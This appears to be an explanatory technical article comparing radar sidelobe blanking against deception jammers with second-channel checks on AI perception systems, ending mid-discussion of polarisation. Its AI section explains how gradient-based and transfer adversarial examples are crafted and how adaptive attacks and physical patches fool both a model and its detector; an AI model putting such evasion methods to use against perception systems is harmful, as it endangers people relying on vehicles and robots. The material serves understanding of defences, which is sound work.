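# Using a second channel to reject spoofed inputs: radar sidelobe blanking and adversarial inputs to AI perception

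## Radar returns, adversarial examples and the idea of a second channel

Sidelobe blanking is a radar technique for rejecting signals that arrive from a direction in which the radar is not pointing. The radar has a second antenna and receiver, used only to check returns from the main ones, and it discards any return that fails the comparison. Engineers who build AI perception systems, the software that recognises pedestrians, road signs or aircraft in sensor data, face a similar problem because an attacker can prepare an input that the system accepts and gets wrong. A second sensor or a second learned model might catch some of these inputs, as the second antenna catches false echoes. The question is under what conditions a second channel can flag an input that the main channel accepts.

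In both fields, the main channel is the sensor or model whose output the system acts on, and the second channel is whatever tests that output.

### How a radar locates an object

A radar transmits a pulse of radio energy and times the echo. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light $c$, so an echo that arrives after a delay $\Delta t$ comes from a distance

$$R = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}.$$

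The US Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) gives the rule of thumb that each microsecond of delay corresponds to about 150 metres of distance. An echo from an aircraft 30 km away therefore takes about 200 microseconds to return.

A radar antenna concentrates its energy into a narrow beam, the main lobe, and is also most sensitive to signals that return along that beam. As a search antenna turns, the echo from an object grows stronger and then weaker. *Radar Measurements*, a US Navy training text, explains that the object's bearing is the one at which the echo peaks. The echo itself does not show where it came from, so the radar infers the direction from where the antenna was pointing at the time, and a sidelobe attack exploits this inference.

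Every real antenna has a main lobe and a series of weaker sidelobes in unwanted directions. Waves from different parts of the antenna's face add up straight ahead and cancel at certain angles to the side. Between those angles the cancellation is incomplete, which produces the sidelobes. An antenna transmits a little through its sidelobes and, more importantly here, also receives through them.

Sidelobes are weaker than the main lobe by factors that are awkward to write out, so engineers use decibels (dB), a logarithmic way to state the ratio of two powers:

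$$\text{dB} = 10 \log_{10}(P_2/P_1).$$

Three decibels is a factor of 2, ten decibels a factor of 10, and thirty decibels a factor of 1,000. A minus sign inverts the ratio, so a sidelobe at −30 dB relative to the main lobe is a thousand times less sensitive. Adding decibels multiplies the ratios, so 7 dB, which is 3 + 3 + 1, equals 2 × 2 × 1.26, or about a factor of 5. An antenna's gain is its intensity in one direction divided by its average over all directions. By the handbook's estimate, a dish with a beam one degree wide has a gain of about 45 dB, or nearly 29,000.

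Every receiver produces noise of its own, so a signal's strength is measured relative to that noise. *On The Optimality of Maisel Sidelobe Blanking Structure* (Coşkun and Candan, 2014) defines the two ratios that the radar literature uses. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the average power of the target's return in the main channel divided by the average power of the receiver noise. The jammer-to-noise ratio (JNR) is the same ratio for the interfering signal, using its power in the main channel after the sidelobe has weakened it. A JNR of 20 dB thus means that the interference is a hundred times as powerful as the noise even after this weakening.

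### A false target through a sidelobe

A jammer is a transmitter that interferes with a radar on purpose. Noise jamming raises the background until the real echo disappears in it. Deception jamming is subtler: the jammer receives the radar's own pulse, alters it and sends it back, so that the radar registers an object that is not there or is somewhere else. Since the 1990s jammers have done this with digital radio frequency memory, hardware that stores a pulse and replays it almost perfectly. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, write the signal at the radar as a sum,

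$$r(t) = \sum_{i} A_i \, s(t-\tau_i)\, e^{j(2\pi f_i t + \phi_i)} + \eta(t),$$

where $s(t)$ is the transmitted pulse, $\eta(t)$ is noise, and each return has its own strength $A_i$, delay $\tau_i$, frequency shift $f_i$ and phase $\phi_i$. The delay gives the apparent distance and the frequency shift gives the apparent speed. The term $i=0$ is the real object and the others are spoofed returns, but all the terms have the same form. Apart from small artefacts of digital copying, a single channel has little in the signal itself by which to sort them.

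A spoofed return only has to cross the radar's detection threshold. Calatrava and colleagues point out that it need not be stronger than the real echo. The jammer's signal also weakens less with distance because it travels only one way, while the radar's pulse spreads out on the way to the target and the echo spreads out again on the way back. Doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its power and the jammer's signal to a quarter. *Countermeasures*, a chapter of a US naval weapons textbook on the Federation of American Scientists' site, calls this advantage "leverage".

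The jammer's advantage can be estimated with made-up but realistic numbers for a radar with a peak power of one megawatt and an antenna gain of 30,000, and an aircraft 50 km away that reflects like a surface of 10 square metres. A jammer at the same distance, transmitting into the main lobe, matches the aircraft's echo with an effective power (transmitter power times antenna gain) of about 10 watts. Through a sidelobe at −30 dB, it needs a thousand times as much, or 10 kilowatts, which a 500-watt transmitter reaches with an antenna gain of 20. The sidelobe's lower gain therefore gives some protection, but not enough. Ordinary objects off to the side cause much less trouble because the sidelobe weakens the radar's signal on the way out and again on the way back, by 60 dB in total, or a factor of a million.

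Suppose the main lobe points north and the jammer, which sits to the east in a sidelobe, sends back a copy of the pulse. The radar registers every return at the bearing of the main lobe, so the copy alone makes the display show an object to the north. According to FAS, the angular error equals the angle between the main lobe and the sidelobe. If the jammer also delays the copy by 67 microseconds, the object appears 10 km further out than the jammer. By repeating a series of such delays as different sidelobes sweep past, one jammer can create false objects over much of the search area.

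Addabbo, Besson and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Detection of Coherent Radar Targets in the Presence of Noise Jamming*, call the antenna the first line of defence. Sidelobe blanking is part of that defence. It uses an auxiliary antenna with roughly the same modest sensitivity in all directions, set slightly above that of the main antenna's sidelobes. A signal that is strong in the auxiliary channel relative to the main one probably came in through a sidelobe, so the radar blanks it. This comparison tests only the signal's direction, so it can't reject a jammer aboard the aircraft that the radar is tracking, which transmits from the right direction.

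### Adversarial examples

In AI perception, a learned model takes the place of the radar's detection circuitry. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. It computes a score for every label, turns the scores into probabilities and outputs the most probable label. An object detector also locates objects, returning a set of boxes in the image, each with a label and a confidence.

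An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define it for a classifier $C$ and a natural input $x$ with label $l$. An altered input $x'$ is adversarial if it is close to $x$ and $C(x') \neq l$. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ in advance and needs $C(x') = t$.

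"Close" needs a measure. One can count the altered pixels, take the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images, or take the largest change to any single pixel. The last of these, written $L_\infty$, is the usual home of the symbol ε, the attacker's budget:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon.$$

With pixel values from 0 to 255, an ε of 8 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8, about 3 per cent of the range, which people hardly notice. The bound is a convention that makes experiments comparable, and attackers outside the laboratory have no reason to respect it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes physical attacks that put stickers on objects, print patterns on clothing, project textures onto traffic signs or disguise a patch as a stain on the road. Each of these changes a few pixels a lot, and the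 attacker is limited by what a printer can print and what a passer-by would find odd.

The standard way to find an adversarial example uses the same calculus as training. During training, a program computes how the model's error would change if each internal parameter moved a little, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient for the pixels, a list of how strongly a small change to each one would push the output towards the wrong label. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label flips, while keeping the image close to the original. Carlini and Wagner's version minimises the sum of two terms, one for the distance from the original image and one that shrinks as the wrong label's score rises relative to the others.

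An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute a gradient exactly. A white-box attacker has them, and a black-box attacker does not. Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an adversary who does not know that a detector is in place, one who knows the detector and its parameters, and one who knows the detector's type and training method but not its parameters. An attacker may therefore know the main model perfectly without knowing that a check exists. An adaptive attack is one designed, with knowledge of the defence, to both fool the main channel and pass the check.

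Some black-box attackers query the model many times and learn from its outputs. Others rely on transfer, since an adversarial example made against one model often fools another, even when the two were trained with different methods and data. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of its parameters to craft an adversarial example, and sends that example to the real system. How often this works has to be measured, but the possibility matters for any second channel that consists of another model, because the same input may fool both models even if the attacker did not target both.

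### A second sensor and a second model

People use "second channel" to mean either another sensor, which measures the scene by different physics, or another model, which processes the same data as the first. Li and colleagues list defences of both kinds, including checks that compare readings across sensors and a speech recognition defence that runs several recognisers on the same audio.

A pattern printed on a shirt can stop an object detector from finding the wearer in colour images. A thermal camera would still show the person as a warm shape, because it records heat rather than colour and the ink by itself has little effect. To hide from both cameras, the attacker has to control the shirt's colours and the heat that reaches the thermal camera. Li and colleagues mention a single garment that does this with separate, non-overlapping patterns for the two kinds of camera, but the attacker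 had to solve a second physical problem on the same piece of cloth.

If the system keeps the colour camera and adds a second detector that reads the same image, controlling the pattern on the shirt is still enough for the attacker, but he now needs a pattern that defeats both models instead of just the first. If he has the parameters of both, he can treat them as one larger model. Carlini and Wagner do this when they attack a classifier guarded by a second network. They combine the two into a single function with one extra label, "adversarial", and run the ordinary gradient attack on it.

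The two attacks also cause different failures. When a jammer inserts a spoofed return, the radar's processing works as designed on a false signal. A second program that reads the same signal should report the same object, and a better program will do so more reliably. When an adversarial sticker is placed on a stop sign, the camera's image is accurate but the model misclassifies it, so a second model with different weaknesses could in principle classify the sign correctly. A second model can therefore help against errors of interpretation, but it can detect false sensor data only from traces the forgery left in those data.

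The radar's auxiliary antenna belongs with the sensors, but it is a borderline case because it receives the same kind of wave as the main antenna at nearly the same place. The two antennas differ only in their patterns of sensitivity, which are fixed in hardware that the jammer cannot reach. If the jammer increases its power, the signal grows by the same factor in both channels.

A system with two sensors does not necessarily check one against the other. Many vehicles combine camera, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into one estimate of the scene. This is called fusion, and it may average out a disagreement between sensors without reporting it. A consistency check instead compares two sensors' outputs and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a threshold.

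### Two ways for a check to fail

Any such check can make two errors. It can accept a spoofed return or an adversarial example, which is a missed deception, or reject a genuine return or input, which is false blanking. For radar, Coşkun and Candan express the first error as the probability that a jammer in a sidelobe produces a false target, and the second as the probability that the radar blanks a real target in the main lobe.

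The choice of threshold trades missed deceptions against false blanking of genuine inputs. A check can catch every deception by rejecting every input, so a detection rate is informative only alongside the false blanking rate. Even a low false blanking rate matters because nearly all inputs are genuine. If a camera delivers 30 images a second and the check wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, it produces 18 false alarms a minute when there is no attack.

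## How sidelobe blanking decides that a return is false

The standard sidelobe blanker is named after Louis Maisel of the Sperry Rand Research Center. In *Performance of Sidelobe Blanking Systems*, Maisel (1968) calculated how well a common two-channel system works and gave figures that engineers could use to choose the auxiliary antenna's gain and the threshold. He wanted to reject pulsed interference from the sidelobe directions and also to stop the radar from acquiring strong but genuine objects there. The calculation is the same for both, so the later literature uses "jammer" for any unwanted signal that enters through a sidelobe.

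### Two gains and one ratio

The auxiliary antenna's flat gain lies far below the main lobe but slightly above the main antenna's sidelobes. Each antenna feeds its own receiver, and after every pulse the radar measures the output power of both receivers for each small interval of distance. Let $u$ be the power in the main channel and $v$ the power in the auxiliary channel. The radar blanks when

$$\frac{v}{u} > F,$$

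where $F$ is a fixed threshold. Blanking discards the main channel's output for that interval. If the ratio stays at or below $F$, the output goes on to the ordinary detection threshold.

Coşkun and Candan (2016), in *Design of Maisel sidelobe blankers with a guarantee on the gap to optimality*, set the main antenna's gain in its main lobe to 1. On that scale, the auxiliary antenna has gain $\omega^2$ and the main antenna's sidelobes have gain $\delta^2$. The ratio $\beta^2 = \omega^2/\delta^2$ is the auxiliary antenna's gain advantage over the main antenna in the sidelobe region.

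Suppose a signal of power $\alpha$ arrives and neither receiver adds any noise. From the main lobe's direction, it produces $u = \alpha$ and $v = \omega^2\alpha$, so the ratio is $\omega^2$. From a sidelobe's direction it produces $u = \delta^2\alpha$ and $v = \omega^2\alpha$, and the ratio is $\beta^2$. The power $\alpha$ cancels in both cases, so extra power does not help the jammer. To pass real targets and blank sidelobe signals, the designer needs

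$$\beta^2 \geq 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \omega^2 \leq F \leq \beta^2.$$

Coşkun and Candan use $\omega^2 = -30$ dB and $\beta^2 = 5$ dB in several comparisons. As ratios, these are 0.001 and 3.16, and the sidelobes are then at −35 dB. An aircraft in the main lobe that produces 1,000 units of power in the main channel produces 1 unit in the auxiliary channel. A jammer in a sidelobe that produces 10 units in the main channel produces 31.6 in the auxiliary channel. Any $F$ between 0.001 and 3.16 separates the two without error.

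The condition $\beta^2 \geq 1$ matters once the receivers add noise. Without noise it seems unnecessary, since one could find an $F$ between $\omega^2$ and $\beta^2$ even with a smaller $\beta^2$. Coşkun and Candan call the noise-free conditions naive and treat them as necessary but not sufficient.

### What noise does to the ratio

If each receiver adds noise with an average power of 1, an aircraft echo with an SNR of 9 dB has a power of about 8 in the main channel. The same echo has a power of only 0.008 in the auxiliary channel, so that channel's output is almost pure noise. The ratio of auxiliary to main output power is now typically about 1/9 instead of 1/1,000. Most of the gap between $\omega^2$ and $\beta^2$ has disappeared, and the auxiliary antenna's exact gain towards the aircraft hardly matters.

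The echo's strength also varies, because an aircraft reflects from many surfaces at once and these reflections reinforce or cancel one another as it turns. Radar engineers describe this variation with a set of standard models, of which Swerling-1 matters most here. In that model, the echo's strength stays constant during one sweep of the antenna and takes a new random value at the next, with weak values more common than strong ones. Sometimes the echo fades so much that noise in the auxiliary channel exceeds it, and the radar blanks a real aircraft.

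Maisel's original analysis assumed a target of constant strength. Finn, Johnson and Peebles extended it to the Swerling models in 1971, and Farina and Gini (1998), in *Calculation of blanking probability for the sidelobe blanking for two interference statistical models*, derived closed expressions for the probability of blanking interference of fixed and of random amplitude. For a Swerling-1 signal the result is short. Let $A$ be the mean power in the main channel, $B$ the mean power in the auxiliary channel and $C$ the squared magnitude of their covariance, which measures how much signal the two outputs share. Then

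$$P\!\left(\frac{v}{u} > F\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \frac{B - FA}{\sqrt{(B+FA)^2 - 4FC}}\right].$$

To derive it, rewrite the condition $v/u > F$ as $v - Fu > 0$. In the Swerling-1 model the two receiver outputs are correlated complex Gaussian variables (random numbers with a strength and a phase), and $u$ and $v$ are their squared magnitudes. The review *Quadratic Forms in Gaussian Random Variables Theoretical Results and Applications* (2026) treats $v/u$ as a special case of a ratio of quadratic forms. A change of variables turns $v - Fu$ into $\lambda_1 E_1 - \lambda_2 E_2$, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are independent exponential variables with mean 1 and

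$$\lambda_{1,2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sqrt{(B+FA)^2 - 4FC} \pm (B - FA)\right].$$

The chance that $\lambda_1 E_1$ exceeds $\lambda_2 E_2$ is $\lambda_1/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is the formula above.

The 2014 paper by Coşkun and Candan supplies the values to put in. For a target in the main lobe,

$$A = \text{SNR} + 1, \qquad B = \omega^2\,\text{SNR} + 1, \qquad C = \omega^2\,\text{SNR}^2,$$

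with the SNR as a plain ratio. For a jammer in a sidelobe, JNR replaces SNR and $\beta^2$ replaces $\omega^2$. The first substitution gives the rate of false blanking and the second gives the rate at which the radar blanks the jammer.

For a weak target, $C$ is small enough to ignore, and the false blanking rate is about $1/(1 + F(\text{SNR}+1))$. A designer who accepts 5 per cent false blanking needs $F \approx 19/(\text{SNR}+1)$, so $F$ depends almost entirely on how weak a target the radar has to protect. Coşkun and Candan advise setting $F$ for the weakest target that can still cross the detection threshold. Stronger targets are then falsely blanked less often.

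At 1 per cent false blanking, the 2014 paper gives a threshold of 10.45 dB, a ratio of about 11, for a fluctuating target with an SNR of 9 dB. For a steady target with an SNR of 9.5 dB, the threshold is −0.84 dB, a ratio of 0.82. Nearly all of this thirteenfold difference comes from fading, which occasionally makes the fluctuating target's echo faint.

### A design case

Coşkun and Candan work through a case with $\omega^2 = -30$ dB. The weakest target has an SNR of 9 dB, and the radar should falsely blank it at most 5 per cent of the time. A jammer in a sidelobe has a JNR of 5 dB, about 3.2 times the noise, and the radar should blank it at least 90 per cent of the time.

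The target fixes the threshold. Its values are $A = 8.94$, $B = 1.008$ and $C = 0.063$. With $F = 2.13$,

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{18.04}{20.04}\right) \approx 0.05.$$

With an antenna advantage of $\beta^2 = 10$ dB, the jammer's values are $A = 4.16$, $B = 32.6$ and $C = 100$, so

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{23.76}{29.48}\right) \approx 0.90.$$

The design barely meets its goal. With $\beta^2 = 7$ dB, $B$ falls to 16.8 and $C$ to 50.1, and the radar blanks the same jammer only 76 per cent of the time. Both values of $\beta^2$ are well above $F$, which is 3.3 dB, so either design would have met the noise-free conditions.

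If the weakest target is stronger, the designer can lower $F$ and catch more jammers with the same antennas. The formula gives these rates for a 5 dB jammer at 5 per cent false blanking:

| SNR of weakest target | Threshold $F$ | Jammer blanked, $\beta^2 = 7$ dB | Jammer blanked, $\beta^2 = 10$ dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 dB | 2.13 | 76% | 90% |
| 12 dB | 1.13 | 89% | 95% |
| 15 dB | 0.59 | 95% | 98% |

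Coşkun and Candan conclude that an auxiliary gain 7 dB above the main antenna's sidelobes is enough if the weakest target is at about 12 dB, but that a 9 dB target requires a 10 dB margin. With the auxiliary gain fixed at −30 dB, the main antenna's sidelobes have to drop from −37 to −40 dB to provide that margin. Engineers can lower the sidelobes by building a larger and more precise antenna, or by accepting a wider beam.

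The 5 per cent is a share of all echoes from a 9 dB target, including faded ones that the radar would have missed anyway. A radar that allows one false alarm from noise in a million decisions sets its detection threshold at about 14 times the mean noise power. An echo above that level fails the ratio test only if noise in the auxiliary channel exceeds 29 times its own mean, which practically never happens. So a radar that decides on single pulses loses almost no real targets to false blanking when there is no interference. A radar can lose real targets if interference arrives with the echo, or if it blanks pulse by pulse and then adds up many pulses that are each too weak to detect alone.

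A designer could amplify the auxiliary signal instead of changing the main antenna, but the amplifier would also multiply the noise in that channel. Multiplying $v$ by some factor has the same effect on the comparison as dividing $F$ by it. Steudel (2010), in *Radar System Having Spoofer, Blanker and Canceler*, a patent granted to the defence company Raytheon, describes a main antenna whose highest sidelobe has 14 dB more gain than a typical auxiliary antenna, so the radar has to amplify the auxiliary channel 25 times. In the design case above, the same amplification would raise false blanking of the 9 dB target from 5 to about 57 per cent. Steudel also warns that if the antennas stand apart, reflections from the ground or nearby objects can weaken a signal at the auxiliary antenna while strengthening it at the main one, and the ratio then no longer shows the direction reliably.

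### How close the ratio comes to the best possible test

Maisel's rule is engineering common sense, and nobody derived it as the best way to use two channels. To find out how much performance it loses, Coşkun and Candan compared it with a test based on a result by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson.

The Neyman–Pearson test takes the pair of complex outputs, $\tilde s$ in the main channel and $\tilde r$ in the auxiliary, and compares the pair's probability density if there is a target in the main lobe, $p_1$, with its density if there is a jammer in a sidelobe, $p_2$. The radar blanks when $p_2/p_1$ exceeds a threshold $\zeta$, which the designer sets to give the permitted rate of false blanking. No other rule with the same or a lower rate of false blanking can catch more jammers, because $p_2 - \zeta p_1$ is positive for every pair that the test blanks and negative for every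 pair that it passes. A different rule has to drop some pairs with a positive value or add some with a negative one, so its total over the blanked pairs is lower.

For Swerling-1 signals, the test reduces to a weighted sum,

$$a|\tilde s|^2 + b|\tilde r|^2 + 2c\,\text{Re}(\tilde r\tilde s^*) > \eta.$$

Maisel's rule has the same form with $a = -F$, $b = 1$, $c = 0$ and $\eta = 0$. It mainly omits the last term on the left, which depends on the phases of the two outputs. A jammer that is strong in both channels makes the two waves rise and fall in step. When a weak target is in the main lobe, the auxiliary channel contains mostly noise, so its phase has no fixed relation to the main channel's phase.

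The weights are where the optimal test becomes impractical. The one for the phase term is

$$c = \frac{\beta\,\text{JNR}}{\beta^2\,\text{JNR} + \text{JNR} + 1} - \frac{\omega\,\text{SNR}}{\omega^2\,\text{SNR} + \text{SNR} + 1},$$

and $a$, $b$ and $\eta$ depend on the same quantities. To apply the test, the radar would need to know the strength of a target that it has not yet detected and of a jammer that may not exist. Coşkun and Candan judge that a radar often can't estimate either reliably while it is operating. The problem eases for strong fluctuating jammers, because JNR nearly cancels in the first fraction, and above about 15 dB the right threshold hardly changes with it. For signals of constant strength the threshold continues to depend heavily on JNR. Maisel's rule needs no JNR at all, and it needs an SNR only once, when the designer chooses $F$.

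In the design case, the formulas for the optimal test give a blanking rate of about 95 per cent at $\beta^2 = 10$ dB, compared with 90 per cent for the simple ratio. At 7 dB, the rates are 90 and 76 per cent. Coşkun and Candan found the same pattern across three models of target fluctuation: the simple ratio performs close to the optimum when $F$ is well below $\beta^2$, but much worse than the optimum as $F$ approaches $\beta^2$.

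The failure is severe once $F$ exceeds $\beta^2$. With $\beta^2 = 5$ dB (3.16) and 1 per cent false blanking, a weakest target of 20 dB allows $F = 0.98$, and the radar blanks a 10 dB jammer 93 per cent of the time. If the weakest target is at 9 dB, $F$ rises to 11 and the radar blanks the same jammer only 5 per cent of the time. It blanks a 20 dB jammer even less often, under 1 per cent of the time, because the ratio for a stronger jammer stays closer to 3.16, which is below $F$.

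Coşkun and Candan's design rule requires the simple ratio to blank at least 90 per cent of jammers and stay within 5 percentage points of the optimum. For a 9 dB target and 5 per cent false blanking, an antenna with $\beta^2 = 7$ dB meets both requirements only against jammers of 13 dB or more. That minimum falls to about 10 dB when $\beta^2$ is 8 dB, to 7 dB when it is 9 dB, and to 5 dB when it is 10 dB. Lowering the sidelobes by one decibel therefore lets the ratio meet both requirements against jammers two or three decibels weaker. These figures come from calculations and simulations that assume Gaussian noise and perfectly matched receivers, so they are better used as a guide to the trade-offs than to predict how a particular radar will perform.

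### Interference that does not stop

Sidelobe blanking is designed on the assumption that each interval of distance contains a target's echo or a jammer's signal, but not both. This is mostly true when a jammer replays short pulses, but not when it transmits noise continuously, because the noise is present at every distance, including the real aircraft's.

The formula also covers a target and a jammer received together if one adds the two signals' contributions. In the design case ($F = 2.13$, $\beta^2 = 10$ dB), the radar falsely blanks a fairly strong 20 dB target 0.5 per cent of the time when there is no jammer. If a noise jammer in a sidelobe also reaches 20 dB in the main channel, the radar blanks the target about 76 per cent of the time. The comparison correctly detects a sidelobe signal, but the radar discards the aircraft's return along with it. An opponent can exploit this by deliberately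 triggering blanking. Yan, Addabbo and colleagues (2019), in *New ECCM Techniques Against Noise-like and/or Coherent Interferers*, recommend blanking only for pulsed interference, because against continuous jammers it would suppress real targets most of the time. Steudel reports that operators sometimes switch blankers off under strong sidelobe jamming.

Sidelobe cancellation is the usual remedy. It also uses an auxiliary antenna, but removes the interference and keeps the rest of the data. The auxiliary channel supplies a copy of the jammer's signal, and the radar estimates how that copy has to change in strength and phase to match the interference in the main channel. It then subtracts the adjusted copy. With the best adjustment, the power left in the main channel is

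$$A - \frac{C}{B}.$$

For a 20 dB jammer and $\beta^2 = 10$ dB, cancellation lowers the main channel's mean power from 101 to 1.1, of which 1 is the receiver's own noise. An aircraft at 9 dB that was hidden by the jamming becomes detectable again. Real receivers never match perfectly, and in practice cancellation lowers a jammer by about 20 to 30 dB.

Cancellation requires at least one auxiliary channel for each jammer. It also requires enough samples of the interference to estimate the adjustment, and a brief false pulse may not provide them. Steudel adds that the subtraction brings the auxiliary channel's noise into the main channel, and that suppressing one sidelobe tends to raise others. He writes that radars therefore generally use only one of the two techniques at a time, cancellation against noise jammers and blanking against repeated pulses.

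Engineers have also combined blanking with jammer cancellation. Steudel's design makes both the main and the blanking antenna insensitive in the direction of a known jammer, so the blanker can stay on for signals from other directions. Wahlgren (2018), in *Sidelobe blanking in the presence of noise-like interference*, simulated a radar that first cancels the noise and then applies the ratio test, and compared it with a version that has several auxiliary channels for the blanking stage. The version with several channels did better when there were few jammers relative to the number of auxiliary antennas, but with more jammers the two performed the same.

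### Checking direction with one array

Many modern radars use an array of small antennas and record the output of each. They can use these outputs to check a signal's direction without a separate auxiliary antenna. The adaptive sidelobe blanker does this with two tests in sequence. The first test estimates the pattern of noise and interference from data at nearby distances, filters that pattern out and measures how much energy matches a signal from the target's direction. A strong signal from the side can still leak through the filter and cross the test's threshold.

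The radar then calculates what fraction of the energy in that interval of distance comes from the target's direction. The fraction is high for a real target and low for a strong sidelobe signal. *Statistical performance analysis of the adaptive sidelobe blanker detection algorithm* (Richmond, 1998) describes this test as a way to reduce the filter's high rate of false alarms when nearby distances are a poor guide to the interference. A return has to pass both tests. *Performance of the adaptive sidelobe blanker detection algorithm in homogeneous environments* (Richmond, 2000) derives exact formulas for the resulting detection and false-alarm rates when the nearby distances are representative.

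Like $v/u$ in Maisel's design, the fraction compares the energy in the expected direction with energy from elsewhere and doesn't depend on the signal's overall strength. Yan and colleagues go further by estimating the strengths of the target and of possible false signals across a set of directions. In their simulations, this lets the radar classify what it received and keep a target that arrives together with a false pulse, where Maisel's blanker would discard both.

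### A jammer in the main lobe

All of these methods depend on the false signal arriving from a different direction than the target, but a jammer aboard the target transmits from the same direction. Wang, Cai and Liao (2025), in *Mainlobe Jamming Suppression Using MIMO-STCA Radar*, describe main-lobe jamming as the harder problem because the antenna amplifies both the jammer's signal and the echo. In their model, the jammer is at the same angle as the target but can make false targets appear at other distances. These can even appear nearer than the jammer if it times its copy of a radar pulse to arrive before the echo from the next pulse.

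The ratio test checks only whether the main antenna is sufficiently more sensitive than the auxiliary one in the signal's direction, so a jammer does not have to be exactly at the centre of the beam to get a false signal through. Without noise, the blanker passes any signal for which the main antenna's gain exceeds $\omega^2/F$. This threshold is −33 dB in the design case, so a false signal can pass even if it enters well down the side of the main lobe.

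A radar has to measure something other than this ratio to separate false targets in the main lobe from real ones. Wang and colleagues have each element of an array transmit with a slightly different delay, so that the received pattern depends on distance as well as angle. A false target at another distance then no longer matches the real one. Other radars compare polarisation, the orientation of the wave's electric field.

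For Maisel's blanker, the limit follows from the formula. A false target in the centre of the main lobe has $A = \text{JNR} + 1$, $B = \omega^2\,\text{JNR} + 1$ and $C = \omega^2\,\text{JNR}^2$, the same values as a real target of the same strength. If it also fluctuates in the same way, the radar blanks it exactly as often as the real one. In the design case that is 5 per cent of the time at 9 dB and 0.5 per cent at 20 dB, so a jammer in the main lobe is more likely to get through if it transmits more power.

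## Comparing polarisations and pairs of antennas

The gain-ratio test cannot reject a jammer aboard the target. This is a serious gap because self-protection is the usual role of deception jammers, according to Calatrava and colleagues. A radar can close part of the gap by measuring how a return responds to two polarisations. Satellite-navigation receivers have a related problem with transmitters that imitate satellites, which they can address by comparing a signal's phase at two antennas.

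### What a digital repeater copies

In the 1970s radars began to process pulses coherently, tracking the wave's phase so that they could add up many echoes in step. The repeater jammers of the time could not keep their copies in step, so adding the copies up strengthened them little. Digital radio frequency memory made this possible. The jammer's receiving antenna turns the radar's pulse into a voltage, which the jammer shifts to a lower frequency, samples and stores. After a chosen delay, the jammer reads out the samples, advances the phase a little with each pulse to imitate movement, and transmits the result. If the phase changed erratically from pulse to pulse, the copy's energy would spread over many apparent speeds and the false target would fade.

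The same hardware can pull a radar off an aircraft it is already tracking, a technique called range gate pull-off. The jammer first returns its copy with almost no delay and more power than the echo, so the tracker follows the stronger signal. The jammer then lengthens the delay in small steps, so the tracked object seems to move away from the aircraft.

However, a simple repeater receives the pulse through a single antenna. A radio wave has a horizontal and a vertical part, and the antenna merges them into one voltage. The repeater stores that voltage in memory and can't recover the two parts from it.

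### Polarisation and the scattering matrix

A radio wave's electric field oscillates at right angles to the direction of travel, and the field's orientation is the wave's polarisation. The field can be horizontal (H), vertical (V) or slanted, and in a circularly polarised wave it rotates once per cycle. Two complex numbers describe any of these polarisations, one giving the strength and phase of the field's horizontal part and the other those of its vertical part.

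Most objects change the polarisation of the waves that they reflect. The scattering matrix states how the echo depends on what the radar transmitted:

$$\begin{pmatrix} E_H^{\text{echo}} \\ E_V^{\text{echo}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} S_{HH} & S_{HV} \\ S_{VH} & S_{VV} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} E_H^{\text{sent}} \\ E_V^{\text{sent}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry $S_{VH}$, for example, is the vertical part of the echo when the radar transmits a horizontal wave. A radar with a horizontal and a vertical antenna can measure the first column by transmitting a horizontal pulse and receiving on both antennas, and the second by doing the same with a vertical pulse. The two pulses are usually at most a few milliseconds apart, so an aircraft hardly turns between them.

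Take a target with the matrix

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det S = 1 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.79.$$

A horizontal pulse comes back almost entirely horizontal, and a vertical pulse comes back almost entirely vertical. The matrix's two columns are therefore not multiples of each other, so it has rank 2 and a nonzero determinant.

A repeater has a matrix too. Zong, Shi and colleagues, in *Detection-Discrimination Method for Multiple Repeater False Targets Based on Radar Polarization Echoes*, model its response as a product of the polarisation of its receiving antenna, $h_r$, and that of its transmitting antenna, $h_t$. In matrix form this is

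$$S_J = K\, h_t h_r^{T},$$

where $K$ contains everything the jammer sets in its memory and amplifier. If the receiving antenna slants at 45 degrees, $h_r = (1, 1)$, and the transmitting antenna sends half as strong a field vertically as horizontally, $h_t = (1, 0.5)$, then

$$S_J = K\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det S_J = K^2(0.5 - 0.5) = 0.$$

The jammer's reply has the same polarisation whatever the radar transmits, and only its strength varies. More power increases the magnitude of $K$ and a different delay changes its phase, but the determinant stays at zero, even when the jammer is in the main lobe.

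Most natural objects satisfy a second relation, reciprocity, which *Fast Matrix Inversion and Determinant Computation for Polarimetric Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2018) states as $S_{HV} = S_{VH}$. The target above satisfies it, but the repeater does not because its two entries are $K$ and $0.5K$.

### Wires, noise and matched antennas

In a thin wire, current flows only along the length. The wire responds only to the part of the field that lies along it and radiates a field with that same orientation. A wire that leans about 27 degrees from the horizontal has a matrix proportional to

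$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has determinant zero. A repeater whose receiving and transmitting antennas both lean at that angle has the same matrix. Neither relation can separate it from the wire, so a radar that rejects every rank-1 return also rejects some real objects.

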